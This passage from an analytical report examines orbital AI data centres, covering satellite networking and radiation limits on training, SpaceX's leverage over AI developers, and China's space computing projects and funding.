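Google proposes flying the satellites close together. Over long distances, halving the gap between two satellites quadruples the light that arrives, so nearby satellites could use ordinary data centre equipment. Each link could then carry 24 wavelengths at 400 Gb/s each, or 9,600 Gb/s in total. Engineers could also divide the telescope's area among four separate beams at 1.25 km, or 16 at 320 metres, which would multiply the capacity again. The bench test reached 800 Gb/s in each direction across a short gap. Forethought credits Suncatcher with only 1,000 to 2,000 Gb/s, which fits the bench result with both directions added together (1,600 Gb/s) rather than the full proposal.

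The example formation in Google's paper has 81 satellites within a radius of one kilometre, at an altitude of about 650 km. Neighbours would be 100 to 200 metres apart. Each satellite follows its own orbit, and the orbits are chosen so that the group changes shape twice per revolution but stays compact. The Earth's slight flattening would gradually pull the group apart. Google calculates that a small adjustment to the group's shape would limit this drift to less than 3 metres per second a year for each kilometre from the centre, which thrusters could easily correct. These results come from simulations, and no operator has flown so many satellites so close together.

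Eighty-one satellites would probably be too few to train a frontier model. If each supplied 100 kilowatts, together they would supply about 8 megawatts. Van Berkel estimates that frontier training uses tens of megawatts, and that this grows 2.2-fold each year. The number of satellites that fit in a flat formation rises with the square of its radius, so 8,000 satellites at the same spacing would need a radius of about 10 km.

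### Modules docked into one structure

In Starcloud's longer-term design, cables could join the chips much as they do in a data centre on the ground, so the computers would not need laser links. Rockets would carry up modules of roughly 40 megawatts each, which would dock with a central spine connected to a large solar array. Twenty-five modules would total a gigawatt.

A very large single structure would be difficult to build, since nobody has assembled anything like it in space. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues rejected this design because people or robots would have to assemble it, the frame would add mass, and the whole structure would have to move to avoid debris. NSDPI adds that long solar panels can start to oscillate and that damage to one subsystem could disable the entire data centre.

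Bargatin, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers*, propose hanging up to 10,000 small computers on a tether tens of kilometres long, with optical fibre running through it. Gravity would keep the tether taut, and the computers would together draw about 20 megawatts. Even with fibre, they intend the system only for inference, because they consider the links needed for training "currently impractical in orbit". *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) describes a smaller design, also for inference, in which copper carries 800 Gb/s over half a metre inside a single satellite.

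### The network as a whole

Training a model across a formation of satellites requires fast individual links and enough of them across the middle of the formation. Engineers measure the capacity across the middle as bisection bandwidth, the rate at which one half of the machines can send data to the other half. Ground clusters use a Clos network, whose layers of switches provide many parallel paths. Van Berkel calculates that such a network has a bisection bandwidth of 28,800 TB per second for 8,000 racks. The same number of satellites with 100 Gb/s lasers would have 2.25 TB per second in a flat grid and 10 TB per second in a cube.

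Training speed then depends on how many operations the chips perform for each byte that crosses the middle. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), and the chips exchange 12 bytes per parameter at each step. With one million tokens per step, this is 6 × 1,000,000 ÷ 12, or 500,000 operations per byte. The cube of satellites could therefore perform at most 5 × 10¹⁸ useful operations per second, compared with about 2 × 10²¹ on the ground.

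Van Berkel concludes that orbital training would be 100 to 1,000 times slower. This result depends on the number of tokens per step, and some developers use far more than a million. Meta used up to 16 million for its largest Llama 3 model in 2024. The table shows the results of van Berkel's method for one million and 16 million tokens per step at both link speeds.

| Arrangement of 8,000 satellites | Slowdown against the ground, 1 million tokens per step | Slowdown, 16 million tokens per step |
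|---|---|---|
| Flat grid, 100 Gb/s links | about 1,800 times | about 110 times |
| Cube, 100 Gb/s links | 400 times | 25 times |
| Flat grid, 10,000 Gb/s links | about 18 times | about 1.1 times |
| Cube, 10,000 Gb/s links | 4 times | none from bandwidth |

Present laser links carry far too little data for this kind of training in orbit under either assumption. With Google's proposed links and large batches of data, bandwidth would no longer rule it out. The figures somewhat understate the difficulty, because the usual all-reduce methods send data across the middle of a grid more than once.

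Other problems would remain even with the faster links. Operators would have to keep 32,000 to 48,000 laser beams pointed at moving satellites, including links between opposite edges of the formation. A signal would take 600 to 1,800 microseconds to cross the network, compared with about 4 microseconds on the ground. In a cube formation, some satellites could shade others' solar panels, and every failed satellite would force traffic onto another route.

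Building more powerful satellites would not solve the network problem. If each satellite had eight times as much computing power, the cube would need only 1,000 of them, but only a quarter as many links would cross its middle. Van Berkel considers adding satellites that serve only as switches, which would imitate a ground network but require even more precise flying. Van Berkel writes that "even a 10-year horizon appears optimistic" for cost-effective training of frontier models in orbit.

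### What radiation does to a training run

Radiation can damage a chip permanently or flip a bit in its memory or circuits. Google checked for both in its proton-beam test by running AI workloads on a Trillium chip and its server. The memory began to show faults at 2,000 rad, but all the other tests kept running up to 15,000 rad, the highest dose. The accumulated radiation caused no permanent failure in the chip.

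The bit flips are more worrying for training. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues recorded about one silent error, a wrong result that triggers no warning, for every 17 rad. At the expected dose of 150 rad a year, each chip would make about nine such errors. For inference, they calculate that a chip answering one request per second would fail on roughly one request in three million. Each of those failures spoils one answer, whereas a wrong gradient in training enters the average used to update every copy of the model.

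Errors are more frequent in larger clusters. If a cluster in orbit had 16,384 chips, the same number as Meta's, and the error rates that Google measured, one of its chips would make a silent error every three to four minutes. Google also recorded a memory error that the chip could detect but not correct for every 44 rad, which implies one every nine minutes in such a cluster. These memory errors stopped the test program. In a training run, the chips would have to restart from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model. If each restart took one minute, the run would lose about a tenth of its time.

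Forethought doubts that radiation will be a serious obstacle, because no single machine holds the full state of a training run, later steps may correct a bad gradient, and stronger error-correcting codes could protect the memory. But it assumes only 0.01 to 0.1 uncorrectable errors per chip per year, while Google's measurement implies about 3.4. Google's engineers think the error rate is probably acceptable for inference, but that its effect on training "requires further study".

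Tests of other chips support the same conclusion. Bargatin and colleagues cite NASA studies in which ordinary GPUs survived 6,000 rad without permanent failure, though radiation sometimes forced them to restart. If a restart interrupts an inference request, another computer can repeat the request within seconds.

### What satellites have trained so far

Starcloud carried out the only known training run of a language model in orbit in December 2025, using NanoGPT on a 60 kg satellite. The satellite had a single GPU, so the run involved no exchange of gradients between GPUs. NanoGPT is a short public program by Andrej Karpathy for training small models, and its best-known examples have about 10 million and 124 million parameters. The model in van Berkel's calculation is about 8,000 times larger than the 124-million-parameter example.

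Google's first Suncatcher prototype is also in orbit, which brings the number of American test satellites to two. Beals (2026) announced in *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit* that it launched on a SpaceX rocket on 1 October 2026. It has four of Google's AI chips and about a kilowatt of solar power. It runs a version of Gemma for only 15 minutes at a time because of the heat, according to *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite* (Rojas, 2026). Beals, who leads the project, called the satellite "a very minimal test".

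At the end of October, Beals (2026) reported the first AI response from one of these chips in orbit in *We’ve received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite*. This was inference, as were the runs of finished models on Chinese satellites. Google plans to launch two more satellites in 2027 to test the connection between them. That experiment will matter more for training because it should show whether a fast link between two satellites can stay aligned in flight.

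### Training with fewer exchanges

Developers can also have the chips exchange data less often. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the groups combine their changes. In the main experiment, eight groups exchanged data every 500 steps and produced a model about as good as one trained in the normal way. At that interval, a 100 Gb/s laser link that needs 16 minutes for each exchange would average about 1.9 seconds per step, close to the 1.7 seconds for a ground rack.

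DiLoCo weakens van Berkel's argument that developers have "no obvious alternatives to all-reduce". It still uses all-reduce, but so rarely that slow links matter much less. The method would suit satellites well, because a tight formation with fast links could act as one group and ordinary lasers could connect it to other formations. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also mention reducing communication to make training less vulnerable to network faults.

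However, the evidence comes from much smaller models. The first DiLoCo experiments used models of up to 400 million parameters. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used a similar method to train INTELLECT-1, which has 10 billion parameters, on one trillion tokens. The computers were on three continents and exchanged about 400 times less data than normal training requires. At six operations per parameter per token, the run took about 6 × 10²² operations, which van Berkel's ground cluster could perform in half a minute. A model trained by hundreds of groups may also be worse than one trained by eight, because the copies can diverge more.

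Satellites could have a more limited role in reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts many problems and the developer adjusts it according to which attempts succeed. Producing the attempts is inference, and separate computers can do it independently. Prime Intellect used scattered computers in this way in 2025 to improve an existing model with 32 billion parameters. Satellites could produce the attempts while a cluster on the ground updates the model. They would regularly need copies of the updated model, but sending a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter over a 100 Gb/s link would take only 80 seconds.

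### Whether training or inference would come first

Forethought expects orbital data centres to handle mostly inference, at least at first, because the links between satellites are too slow for frontier training. NSDPI instead names AI training and large simulations as the strongest near-term use. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, lists training as a possible use but does not rank it first.

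NSDPI's first reason is that training tolerates delay, because developers schedule it in batches and no user is waiting for an answer. Training can tolerate delay between a satellite and the ground, but the chips still have to exchange data quickly with one another. The delay to the ground is also only a minor disadvantage for inference. Forethought estimates it at a few milliseconds for satellites in low orbit, though the dawn-dusk orbit makes it longer for some places.

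NSDPI also argues that training uses enormous amounts of power, which orbit can supply without a grid connection. But chips need power and cooling for inference too, and Bargatin and colleagues attribute most of the growth in data centre demand to inference. NSDPI overstates the case in writing that a vacuum removes the cooling constraint, since Google's four-chip satellite has to stop after 15 minutes because of heat.

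Training in orbit would require little data transfer to and from the ground, but this gives it no great advantage over inference, which also requires little. A training run needs to send down only the finished model. A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter occupies 2 TB, which a Starlink satellite with a 20 Gb/s downlink could deliver in about 13 minutes. Sending up 15 trillion tokens of text, or about 60 TB, would take less than seven hours at the same speed. Bargatin and colleagues estimate that inference requires 20 Gb/s for every two megawatts of computing.

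NSDPI bases its ranking on a white paper by Starcloud, which has a commercial interest in orbital data centres, and on Google's Suncatcher paper, which does not settle how radiation affects training. NSDPI's discussion of uses does not consider the gradients that chips must exchange during training.

Forethought makes a stronger case for inference in orbit than for training, but inference requires satellites large enough to hold the model. Van Berkel estimates that serving a trillion-parameter model to many users now takes a handful of racks, and expects that a single satellite will be enough as chips become more efficient. The small computers on Bargatin's tether would hold models of only about 10 gigabytes.

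NSDPI's argument is strongest for small, specialised models. Its examples are analysing satellite images and classifying signals, where the data may already be in orbit and a military user may pay more for a separate system. One satellite could train such a model without laser links. Running at half its theoretical speed, a satellite as powerful as one of van Berkel's racks could perform all the calculations used to train INTELLECT-1 in about three days.

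## How orbital computing would change the position of AI companies

SpaceX would gain more from orbital computing than any other AI company, because it already owns the rockets, satellites and laser network. It would probably profit first by supplying its competitors, as it already does on the ground, where Anthropic and Google both rent computers from it. No frontier developer has announced a signed contract for computing in orbit. The ranking of developers could begin to change if one company added around 10 GW in orbit in a single year, but only if its rivals could not buy comparable capacity.

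### Who owns each part of the chain

To run AI models in orbit, a company needs chips, satellites to carry them and rockets to launch the satellites. It needs a licence for radio spectrum, even if only for a backup link, and a laser network that relays data to ground stations. It also needs a good model and paying customers. A company that lacks one of these has to buy it, often from a competitor.

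In the table, "own" means the company makes or runs the item itself, and a dash means it has no known activity there.

| | SpaceX | Google | Amazon and Blue Origin | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta | Starcloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Buys from Nvidia | Own design | Own design | Mostly buys | Rents or buys | Buys, some own design | Buys from Nvidia |
| Satellites | Own | With Planet | Own | – | – | – | Own |
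| Launch | Own | Buys from SpaceX | Own, and buys from SpaceX | – | – | – | Buys from SpaceX |
| Spectrum licence for a data centre fleet | Yes | No | Applied | – | – | – | No |
| Laser relay | Own (Starlink) | First link test due in 2027 | Own, under construction | – | – | – | Buys from SpaceX |
| Ground stations | Own | Through partners | Own | – | – | – | Through Starlink |
| AI models | Own | Own | Own | Own | Own | Own | – |
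| Customers | Own users and rival developers | Own | Own | Own | Own | Own | A few early ones |

SpaceX mainly lacks chips, while Google mainly lacks launch capability. Amazon and Blue Origin together have nearly everything needed for orbital computing, but they are separate companies that share a founder. Tokos (2026) points out in *Orbital data centers’ feasibility gap is a governance risk* that Amazon's satellite internet network, Amazon Leo, still relies on SpaceX for launches. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have models and customers but no rockets or satellites.

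### The case for a lasting SpaceX lead

Forethought argues that a fully reusable Starship would make SpaceX the only provider of cheap heavy launches for several years. It estimates that the closest competitors are three to five years behind. Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket carries 45 tonnes to low orbit, compared with 150 to 200 tonnes for Starship. At Forethought's 41 kg of satellite per kilowatt, a New Glenn flight would carry 1.1 megawatts of computing and a Starship flight 3.7. Blue Origin landed a New Glenn booster in November 2025, but it has shelved its work on a reusable upper stage.

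SpaceX could use those years to sell orbital computing at a loss while it proved the design, built up its suppliers and secured good orbits. Competitors with equally good rockets would then enter a market that SpaceX already dominated. SpaceX has the money to try this, since it raised about $75 billion in June by selling more than 555 million shares at $135 each.

Satellite internet offers a precedent. SpaceX operates more than 10,000 satellites, while the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, said in March 2026 that Amazon would miss its next deployment target by roughly 1,000 satellites. SpaceX owes much of that lead to cheap, frequent launches. But a household beyond the reach of cables has few alternatives to a satellite connection, whereas an AI company can run the same model in a data centre on the ground. SpaceX would therefore have to compete with those data centres as well as with other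 launch companies.

### What the lead would be worth

Chips cost the same in orbit as on the ground, which limits the cost advantage of orbital computing. By Forethought's figures, orbit would save 5 per cent if launch cost $100 per kilogram, and 18 per cent if launch cost $50 per kilogram and the equipment were much lighter. Savings of that size would raise SpaceX's profits but would do little to make a weaker model the best one.

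The same figures imply a limit on what SpaceX could charge rivals for launches. At 41 kg per kilowatt, every extra $100 per kilogram in the launch price adds $4.1 billion to the cost of a gigawatt. If SpaceX's own launches cost $100 per kilogram, a mark-up of about $44 per kilogram would cancel the $1.8 billion per gigawatt that a rival would save by building in orbit instead of on the ground. SpaceX could charge much more than this only if its rivals could no longer expand on the ground, for lack of electricity, equipment or permits.

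SpaceX's plans suggest that this point is some way off. Musk expects the company to have at least 13 GW of computing online by the end of 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (2026). The first AI1 satellite will not fly before the third quarter of that year, so nearly all of the 13 GW would be on the ground. In November SpaceX announced $74 billion of new data centres in Arizona and Texas.

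This spending is better evidence of what SpaceX expects in the next few years than its warning to investors that orbital computing may never be profitable. In that warning, SpaceX also described the plans as technically complex and unproven (Via Satellite's *Daily News Feed*, 2026, citing Reuters).

A chip shortage would weaken SpaceX's position further. Nvidia may sell the Kyber Galaxy computer to other satellite makers, and it can direct its chips to the customers who pay most. Google designs its own chips. In a shortage, Google could have chips but too few rockets, and SpaceX could have the opposite problem, so both would have a reason to cooperate.

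SpaceX's AI models are a further weakness. Musk has told employees that the company is falling behind Anthropic, OpenAI and others in AI, according to a New York Times report summarised in IT之家's *马斯克承认AI研发落后对手* (2026). In August he briefly renamed an internal group chat "Sell compute because we can't compete". *Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he also told staff that the money each chip earns matters more than benchmark scores. The AI division now brings in more than half of SpaceX's revenue, much of it from renting computing power to competitors. SpaceX therefore already has a great deal of computing power but no leading model, and adding more in orbit would not by itself close the gap.

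### What the AI developers have agreed to

The known contracts between SpaceX and AI developers are for computers on the ground.

| Developer | Ground computing from SpaceX | Orbital computing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Up to $120.5 billion into 2029; about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery | Has "expressed interest" in several gigawatts with SpaceX |
| Google | $920 million a month, October 2026 to June 2029 | Has its own Project Suncatcher; in talks with SpaceX |
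| Reflection AI, a US start-up | $150 million a month through 2029 | None known |
| OpenAI | None known | Chief executive has dismissed it for this decade |
| Meta | None known | None known |

At full delivery, the three contracts would bring SpaceX about $4.2 billion a month, or $50 billion a year.

Anthropic turned to SpaceX because it was short of computing power. It had planned for tenfold growth, but in the first quarter of 2026 its revenue and usage grew at an annualised rate of 80-fold, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). In May it rented all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. SpaceX said at the time that its own models would continue to run on Colossus 2. By June the agreement covered about 325,000 GPUs across both sites.

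Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* covers orbital computing in one sentence, which mentions interest in "multiple gigawatts" but no price, date or obligation. The Next Web's *Anthropic raises Claude Code and Opus API rate limits* confirms that the companies had signed no agreement on it. SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026) presents SpaceX as the only organisation able to make orbital computing "a near-term engineering program", though with the condition "if engineering challenges can be overcome". Expressing interest did not commit Anthropic to anything, and it helped SpaceX, which was about to sell shares to the public.

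The ground contracts are large but easy to leave. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Anthropic's two main agreements have fixed periods that end in January and March 2027, after which either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. Google can also leave on 90 days' notice from 2027, according to *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026).

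The two sides have sent conflicting signals about future cooperation. Musk says that Anthropic may want another 10 GW. *Musk* (2026), a Serbian news digest, reports that Anthropic executives had told analysts a week earlier that they would not extend the deal beyond the middle of 2027. Musk has an interest in reporting high demand, while Anthropic has an interest in not appearing to depend on a rival.

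Anthropic has other suppliers. It has agreements for up to 5 GW with Amazon and 5 GW with Google and the chip company Broadcom, as well as contracts with Microsoft and the data centre company Fluidstack. 龙's *Anthropic与SpaceX算力协议规模曝光* reports that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion on infrastructure with six partners over ten years. SpaceX's share was then $84.5 billion, or 16 per cent. The share is higher over the next few years, because the SpaceX agreements run only into 2029 and the companies have since enlarged them.

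Google is a customer of SpaceX and a possible competitor. It invested early in the company, rents about 110,000 GPUs from it and bought a SpaceX launch for the first Suncatcher satellite. Google pays about $8,400 per GPU each month, while Anthropic's June terms came to about $3,800. The difference probably reflects newer chips and other equipment in Google's package, so it is poor evidence that SpaceX favours one customer over another.

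OpenAI has the most reason to avoid depending on SpaceX, since Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, has sued it. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had explored investing in Stoke Space, a start-up developing a fully reusable rocket, but that the talks were no longer active. In February 2026 Altman called orbital data centres ridiculous under present conditions and said they would not matter at scale this decade.

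### Starcloud's dependence on SpaceX

Starcloud builds its own satellites and sells computing to outside customers, but it relies on SpaceX to reach orbit and to communicate from there. In May 2026 it ordered more than 50 Starlink laser terminals, enough for two on each of at least 25 satellites, according to SpaceNews' *Starcloud orders Starlink lasers for orbital data center network*. Starcloud would send data over the Starlink network rather than through slower ground links of its own.

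Each terminal can carry up to 25 Gb/s over 4,000 km. Bargatin and colleagues estimate that two megawatts of inference need 20 Gb/s. At that rate, Starcloud's planned 200-kilowatt satellite would need about 2 Gb/s. The terminals are therefore fast enough to serve users, but far too slow for training a large model across satellites.

A SpaceX Falcon 9 is due to launch Starcloud-2, which has about eight kilowatts of power, in January 2027. The 200-kilowatt Starcloud-3 is to fly on SpaceX's Starship, which Starcloud's chief executive, Philip Johnston, expects to be ready for customers in mid-to-late 2028. Johnston says the company can "tread water" until then with smaller satellites. If Starship is late, or if SpaceX fills its early flights with its own satellites, Starcloud will have to wait longer.

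Johnston expects SpaceX to use its orbital computers mainly for xAI and Tesla, leaving the wider market to companies such as Starcloud. But SpaceX rents much of its capacity on the ground to outside developers and earns more that way, which suggests otherwise. If it did the same in orbit, Starcloud would compete with the company that launches its satellites and carries its data.

SpaceX has so far sold launches to competitors, including Amazon Leo and the satellite internet company OneWeb. It profits from those sales and has had rockets to spare. Orbital computing would make such sales less attractive, because SpaceX would need thousands of Starship flights for its own fleet and every flight it sold would delay its own satellites.

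### The competition arguments before the FCC

Amazon and Viasat raised some of these concerns in their unsuccessful petitions to the FCC against Starmind. According to SpaceX, Amazon argued that the plan was speculative and anticompetitive, and that a "wall of satellites" would obstruct other companies' launches. Viasat warned of congestion, radio interference and monopoly. Blue Origin accepted that several operators can share low orbit, but asked the FCC to state in the licence that SpaceX had no exclusive right to any altitude.

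SpaceX replied that a plan nobody will carry out cannot harm competitors. But the two objections are compatible, because a company can discourage investment in rival projects by announcing a huge fleet, even if it never builds all of it. Tokos similarly argues that the promise of orbital data centres can raise SpaceX's stock market valuation, and with it the company's power over competitors, before the technology works. The Brookings Institution, which published the article, discloses that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are among its donors.

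SpaceX's answer on exclusivity is stronger. It did not ask for exclusive rights to any orbit, and it would need very little radio spectrum. It also pointed out that Amazon had itself asked the FCC to keep Starlink's second-generation satellites at or below 580 km, away from most of the altitudes Amazon wanted.

The claim that the fleet would leave plenty of room is weaker. SpaceX calculated that its satellites would occupy 0.005 per cent of the 1.1 trillion cubic kilometres between altitudes of 500 and 2,000 km, treating each orbit as a ring one kilometre thick. But orbital data centres compete for the few orbits that stay in sunlight. In the sample layout that SpaceX gave the FCC, about half of the million satellites share just 44 near-polar orbits, of the type that includes the dawn-dusk orbit. Each orbit would hold more than 11,000 satellites, spaced only about 4 km apart.

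SpaceX would fill some of the best orbits, but a rival could still use others at different altitudes. SpaceX's 44 orbits would lie between 707 and 744 km and between 967 and 1,002 km, while Google's proposed formation would fly at about 650 km.

### How much orbital capacity would change the ranking

Whether orbital computing could change the ranking of AI developers depends on how much capacity it adds compared with what the industry adds on the ground. The forecast of about 100 GW of new ground capacity by 2030 averages 20 GW a year over five years. The later years will probably bring more, since SpaceX alone could add about 10 GW in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX Could Add About 10 Gigawatts of Ground AI Capacity* (2026). The example therefore also uses an assumed rate of 40 GW a year.

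If a company adds *x* gigawatts in orbit and the industry adds *g* on the ground, the company's orbital share of new capacity is *x* ÷ (*x* + *g*). The last column assumes instead that chip makers can supply only 40 gigawatts in total, so every chip in orbit leaves one fewer for the ground. The lower number of flights is based on SpaceX's specification for AI1 (10.5 megawatts per flight), and the higher number on Forethought's slow scenario (3.7 megawatts per flight).

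| Added in orbit in one year | Starship flights | Share if the ground adds 20 GW | Share if the ground adds 40 GW | Share if chips limit the total to 40 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW | 95–270 | 5% | 2% | 2.5% |
| 10 GW | 950–2,700 | 33% | 20% | 25% |
| 50 GW | 4,800–13,500 | 71% | 56% | Not possible |

One gigawatt of orbital computing would change AI companies' positions little. It would be a tenth of what SpaceX may add on the ground in 2027, and the current limit of about 145 Starship launches a year would allow it only if the satellites were nearly as light as SpaceX says.

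If SpaceX added ten gigawatts in a single year, it would gain as much capacity as Anthropic's agreements with Amazon and Google provide in total. Even if the satellites could only run finished models, SpaceX could move that work to orbit and use more of its ground computers for training. But the chips would cost about $256 billion at Forethought's price, so SpaceX would need either far more capital than it raised in June or customers willing to pay in advance. Those customers would expect to use the satellites, so the new capacity would strengthen the developers that rented it.

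A company that launched 50 GW of computing a year would add more than everyone else combined added on the ground, if ground additions were 40 GW or less. Those 50 GW would require $1.3 trillion of chips. Forethought's fast scenario implies additions on this scale by 2030. In its slow scenario, only 4 GW is launched in 2031, which would be about 9 per cent of new capacity if the ground added 40 GW.

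The ranking could therefore change at around 10 GW a year if the chips were additional to those on the ground, and if their owner kept the capacity or chose who got it and had a model good enough to benefit. SpaceX does not currently have such a model. Google does, and it also has its own chips, so orbital computing could help Google more than SpaceX as an AI developer if Google could buy enough launches.

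### What one company could control

The larger effect may be on who decides which developers can grow. SpaceX can end its contracts with Anthropic. If it gave notice as soon as the contracts' fixed periods ran out, Anthropic would lose all the capacity they provide by about the end of May 2027.

SpaceX told the SEC in June that it could easily find other customers for the computers Anthropic uses, because capacity for frontier AI is so scarce. That scarcity would also make it hard for Anthropic to replace them. But SpaceX also depends on Anthropic. A single customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5 per cent of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. SpaceX would lose that revenue if it cut Anthropic off, at least until it found a replacement.

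Orbital computing would shift bargaining power further towards SpaceX. On the ground, Anthropic can turn to Amazon, Google or Microsoft, but for several years SpaceX might be the only company able to launch gigawatts of computing capacity into orbit. A developer that owned its satellites would be better protected than one that rented them, since SpaceX could not take them back, but it would still need SpaceX to replace them every five years and perhaps to relay their data.

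Tokos compares the risk to that posed by the chartered trading companies of the seventeenth century, which gained control of essential infrastructure and influence over diplomacy. The comparison would fit if much of the world's AI ran in orbit. But as long as data centres on the ground can expand, it exaggerates SpaceX's power, because a customer that SpaceX refuses to launch can still build on the ground.

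Tokos proposes a task force in which US agencies would jointly examine market power, environmental effects and technical claims. This would fill a gap, since the FCC's bureau did not assess whether the satellites would work economically. But a review would not oblige SpaceX to sell anything to a competitor. Requiring SpaceX to offer launches and laser relay on equal terms would address competitors' dependence on it more directly, much as US law long required railways and telephone companies to serve all customers. The hardest part of such a rule to write and enforce would be the limit on how many flights SpaceX could reserve for its own satellites.

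## What the United States and China would each gain

If heavy launches become cheap, orbital data centres would help the United States more than China in the competition over large AI models. American developers can buy the best chips but struggle to get enough power for them, which orbit could provide. China builds power stations quickly but lacks advanced chips, and moving data centres to orbit would not fix that shortage. Most Chinese projects are instead meant to process data that satellites collect, which takes far less computing power and far fewer launches.

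### China's projects

Zhejiang Lab, a non-profit research institute supported by Zhejiang province, leads the Three-Body Computing Constellation. Companies and universities build the satellites, according to 汪 and 盛 (2026) in *双星发射！三体计算星座加速组网*. ADA Space, a company in Chengdu, supplied the first 12, which launched on one rocket in May 2025. Each can perform up to 744 trillion operations per second, and lasers connect them at up to 100 Gb/s, according to the state broadcaster CGTN. Two more satellites joined in July 2026, one carrying a GPU from the Chinese company MetaX.

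*三体计算星座* (蒋, 宁 and colleagues, 2026) reports that the satellites identified a fire in north-west China in November 2025 while taking routine pictures. In February 2026 three of them shared the work of mapping partly frozen bodies of water. Zhejiang Lab plans about 100 satellites by 2027 and 1,000 by 2032.

ADA Space also has a programme of its own, Star Compute, with 2,800 planned satellites. According to Ma's *China firm outlines plan for space-based computing network for AI agents*, 2,400 would be for inference and 400 for training. Reports often treat the two constellations as one because the first 12 satellites count towards both. ADA wants about 1,000 in service before 2030 and the rest by 2035, though CGTN gives 2030 as the date for all 2,800. The company launched eight more in October 2026 to test model training, laser links and a 10-kilowatt-class liquid cooling system (Deng, 2026,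 *China launches eight new satellites to advance space-based AI computing network*).

Orbital Chenguang, a Beijing start-up, has the most ambitious design. It grew out of the Astro-future Institute of Space Technology, which the city government supports. The company and the institute plan 16 very large spacecraft in an orbit with almost constant sunlight, according to China in Space's *China Seriously Backs Space-Based Compute With Over 57 Billion Yuan Financed*. They intend to test the technology until 2027, complete a second constellation by 2030, and then dock modules in orbit until the system reaches a gigawatt in 2035.

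Their first test satellite, Chenguang-1, reached orbit on 24 July 2026 carrying a server with eight AI processors, as 北京日报's *京研“算力上天”技术启动验证* (2026) reports. It weighs about 400 kg and has at most 6 kilowatts of power. The institute opened it to outside users in November, according to 北京青年报's *太空数据中心在轨技术试验平台上线运行 北京面向全国开放卫星在轨算力* (2026). The newspaper reports that the satellite has completed training as well as inference tasks, but doesn't give the sizes of the models.

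The China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC), the state's main rocket and satellite contractor, wants to put gigawatt-scale computing in orbit during the 2026–2030 five-year plan. It is unclear whether CASC would build the satellites or only coordinate private companies, according to China in Space. A gigawatt of satellites would weigh 41,000 tonnes, based on Forethought's estimate of 41 kg per kilowatt. All the world's launch operators apart from SpaceX put a combined total of less than 1,850 tonnes into orbit between 2023 and March 2026, so CASC is very unlikely to reach a gigawatt by 2030.

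Shanghai has two orbital computing projects. Fudan University and a local company are developing the first, Xingshu ("Star Hub"), and would rent out its computers by the hour (Ling 2026, *China targets new space-based computing network*). They plan to start with two computing satellites and 12 smaller ones that process data on the spot, then expand to 150 and finally to about 1,000 (朱 2026, *Shanghai showcases satellites of its space-based computing network for AI*). Shanghai presented the second project, the Pearl Constellation, in September. Its operator, Orient Space Computing, has signed up 27 partners and aims for a gigawatt in the long term (Yicai Global, *Shanghai Unveils New GW-Class Space-Based Computing Network Project*).

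In the table, a dash means that no figure or launch is known.

| Project | Sponsor | Known funding | In orbit | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-Body | Zhejiang Lab | – | At least 14 satellites | About 100 by 2027, 1,000 by 2032 |
| Star Compute | ADA Space | HK$750 million from its flotation | 20, including the 12 it shares with Three-Body | About 1,000 before 2030, 2,800 by 2035 |
| Orbital Chenguang | Astro-future Institute, Beijing | 140 million yuan earlier, plus an undisclosed share sale | 1 | 1 GW by 2035 |
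| CASC | Central government | – | – | Gigawatt scale by 2030 |
| Xingshu | Fudan University and a Shanghai company | – | – | 14, then 150, then about 1,000 |
| Pearl | Orient Space Computing, Shanghai | – | – | Tests from 2027, first network by 2030 |
| Nebula | Chinese Academy of Sciences and state firms | 1.5 billion yuan of registered capital | – | No published size |
| Tiansuan | Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications | – | 8 | 300 |

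### Credit lines and cash

Twelve banks have offered Orbital Chenguang credit lines worth up to 57.7 billion yuan ($8.4 billion) in total, by far the largest sum in reports on the Chinese projects. The company cannot use this money immediately, according to TechRepublic's *China Startup Secures $8.4B in Credit Lines for Orbital Data Center Push* (2026). Banks can normally set conditions before they lend, and the company would have to repay whatever it borrowed. The project's known earlier funding, from Lenovo and the city of Beijing, came to at least 140 million yuan, about one four-hundredth of the credit lines.

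Even the full $8.4 billion would cover only about a quarter of a gigawatt at the $35 billion in Forethought's $100 launch scenario.

ADA Space raised HK$750 million, or about $96 million, in its Hong Kong flotation on 13 November, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI satellite maker Adaspace slips in Hong Kong debut* (2026). SpaceX raised almost 800 times as much in June. ADA Space also had orders for 114 satellites worth 3.48 billion yuan, as TechNode's *Adaspace Put AI on Satellites. Now It Wants to Sell Computing Time* (2026) reports, but under some contracts it can record part of the revenue only after the satellite passes its tests in orbit.

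Nebula's 1.5 billion yuan is registered capital, the sum that shareholders commit to pay into a Chinese company. The law generally gives them up to five years to pay, so Nebula may not have received the full amount yet.

### Five chips' worth of computing

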